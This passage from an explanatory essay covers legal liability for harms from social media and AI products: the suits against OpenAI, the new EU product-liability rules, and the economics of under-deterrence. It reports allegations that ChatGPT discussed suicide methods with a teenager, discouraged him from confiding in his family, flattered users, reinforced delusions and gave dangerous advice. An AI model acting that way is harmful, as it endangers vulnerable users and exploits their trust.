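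The evidence for the individual measures is uneven. Hiding likes did not improve general well-being in Instagram's own study, so that part of the settlement may achieve little. Meta could test the measures by introducing them to randomly chosen groups of teenagers a few months apart. The auditor is supposed to assess how effective the measures are, and a staggered start would make that much easier.

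### The suits against OpenAI

Families began suing OpenAI before the states did. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death, saying that he had broken its terms by getting around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. By October 2026, the company faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

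In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their consumer-protection laws. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. They also say OpenAI misled the public about its safety.

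Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want court orders to change how ChatGPT works, along with penalties and damages. Some states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. A judge could fairly easily check whether ChatGPT sends parents an alert, but would find it far harder to decide whether a model is aligned, because the researchers who build such models don't agree on a test for alignment.

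OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that it wants rules for the whole industry instead of one company. It told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, building skills or getting work done. That figure is relevant to whether ChatGPT does good overall, but it doesn't address the complaint. For example, if 1% of teenagers used ChatGPT for five hours a day and the rest for ten minutes, the average would still be under 13 minutes.

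The plaintiffs have one advantage over Kaley because a chat log records exactly what the product told the user, though it can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. Section 230 may also protect OpenAI less, since no other user wrote ChatGPT's replies. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot go ahead, but the companies later agreed to settle, so no higher court will rule on the case.

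State consumer-protection suits can avoid much of this difficulty because they can focus on whether the company misled the public. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms.

### Europe treats software as a product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985. Unlike British law, which leaves the question open, it counts software as a product, whether the software comes inside a toy or through a website. It exempts free, open-source software that someone supplies outside a business.

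An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of data not used for work. The user whose spreadsheet ChatGPT emptied could have a claim if it held private data, but not if it held business records. The directive also drops an old €500 threshold for property damage.

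Its rules on evidence could matter most for AI. Once an injured person has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

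Suppose an AI teddy bear tells a child how to light a match and the child starts a fire. The parents have no access to the model or the toymaker's test results, and the bear gives a different answer when they ask again. Under the new EU rules, they could demand the log and the launch file. If the toymaker is in Singapore, they could claim compensation from the company that imported the bear into the EU. A bad software update also counts as a defect if the toymaker still controls updates.

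The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy, so people with those complaints have to rely on other laws. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make some other claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Why a company may pay for a twentieth of the harm

Suppose a fault in a chatbot will harm 1,000 people, each by the equivalent of $50,000. The total harm H is $50 million, and fixing the fault costs $10 million. The fix is plainly worthwhile for society. But if only one harmed person in twenty recovers damages, the company can expect to pay

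$50 million × 1/20 = $2.5 million.

The company saves $7.5 million by not fixing the fault. In general, suppose a fault causes harm H, the fix costs c, and the company pays damages for a share q of the harm. Society gains from the fix when c < H, but the company gains only when c < qH. A fix that costs between qH and H would therefore benefit society but lose the company money. Legal fees, lost customers and court-ordered changes narrow this gap, but the company can reduce some of those costs by settling quietly.

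Ordinary conditions can produce a share as low as one in twenty. If half the people harmed realise that the product caused the harm, a fifth of those sue, and half of those who sue succeed, then q = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05.

In theory, a court could close the gap by multiplying damages by 1/q, which here is 20. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made this argument in *Punitive Damages* (1998). The Los Angeles jury doubled Kaley's compensation, which would be enough only if half of the people harmed in the same way recovered damages. The US Supreme Court has suggested that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. At that limit, the total would be ten times the compensation, half of what is needed when a harmed person has a one-in-twenty chance of recovering damages.

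The need to prove causation can reduce liability further. The chatbot update described earlier raised a harm from 0.10% to 0.12% of users. Out of every 12 users harmed, ten would have been harmed anyway, so the chance that the update caused any one person's harm is one in six. Civil courts normally require claimants to show that causation is more likely than not. On those statistics alone, every claimant would lose, although with 500 million users the update would have harmed 100,000 extra people. A product has to more than double a risk before statistics alone favour the claimant. Otherwise, the claimant needs evidence from their own case, such as a chat log that shows the harm developing.

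Losses can also be too small to pursue. If a shopping assistant overcharges two million people by $5 each, the total is $10 million, but it isn't worth hiring a lawyer to recover $5. Group lawsuits can combine such claims, though many companies try to prevent them through their terms of service. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of everyone, and a minimum award like California's $1,000 can make an individual claim worthwhile.

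A company can't pay more in damages than it has, so a toymaker with $1 million in assets risks losing the same amount whether its AI bear causes $1 million of harm or $20 million. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that this problem and the chance of escaping a lawsuit both favour regulation, while liability has the advantage when companies know more about the risks than regulators do. The argument for regulation fits AI toys well, because their makers are often small or abroad and much of the harm would be hard to trace. Liability can do more with a large chatbot company, which can pay damages and knows its product far better than any official does.

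### What stricter law could cost

The cost of checking falls hardest on small firms because a test costs the same however many products they sell. The $57,000 trial of a talking bear described earlier would add $2.85 to the cost of each toy for a company that sells 20,000 of them, but less than six cents for one that sells a million. Evidence from privacy law suggests that such costs matter. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, found that the EU's data-protection law led about a third of the apps on Google's store to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. The researchers estimated that consumers lost out because some of the missing new apps would have been popular, though many apps disappear without much loss.

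Lower fees and simpler paperwork are good ways to ease the burden on small companies. The FDA, for example, charges small businesses a quarter of its usual fee for a 510(k) review. Small companies should still have to pass the safety tests, because a dangerous toy bear can hurt a child whatever the size of the company that made it. Model developers could reduce the cost of testing by running one set of child-safety tests that many toymakers could build on.

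Critics also warn that fear of lawsuits makes products too cautious. A user can sue over bad medical advice but is unlikely to sue over good advice that a company removed to avoid lawsuits. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that suppliers pulled back from the implant market, and patents for new implants fell sharply, after patients with faulty jaw implants sued the chemical company that had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each. OpenAI or Google might similarly stop serving small health companies if they became liable for everything those customers built.

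Yet the same two economists found the opposite effect in *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017). When American states limited doctors' liability, patents for medical devices fell, apparently because doctors had less reason to want technology that prevents mistakes. So the effect depends on who is liable and whether they can reduce the risk. The jaw-implant supplier could not redesign the implant. A model developer can reduce many of a chatbot's faults, and a toymaker can choose the chatbot's filters and instructions, so each should be liable for the part it controls.

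The objection to liability most relevant to checking is that it punishes companies for finding out about harm. After the August settlement, News From The States reported that Washington, D.C.'s attorney general had accused Meta of lying about safety, citing company research that "confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful". A lawyer at another company could easily conclude that not doing such research is safer.

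Some evidence suggests that companies think this way about unwelcome findings. Court filings made public in November 2025 describe a 2020 Meta study, known as Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The school districts suing Meta say it ended the work and withheld the results because they were bad. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. Outsiders learned of the study only because the lawsuit gave the districts' lawyers access to Meta's files.

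A company can also be liable for risks it didn't know about. Negligence covers those that a reasonable company would have discovered, and the new European directive can cover defects the company never looked for. But it is hard to prove in court that a study the company never ran would have found harm, so a company may still gain by not looking.

Lawmakers could remove that choice by requiring large companies to measure specified harms and report the results to a regulator. They could also reduce the penalty for a company that finds a problem, reports it promptly and fixes it, and keep the higher penalty for one that hides it. People already hurt would still receive full compensation. This would give researchers an argument to use with the company's lawyers, who now have good reason to advise against the research.
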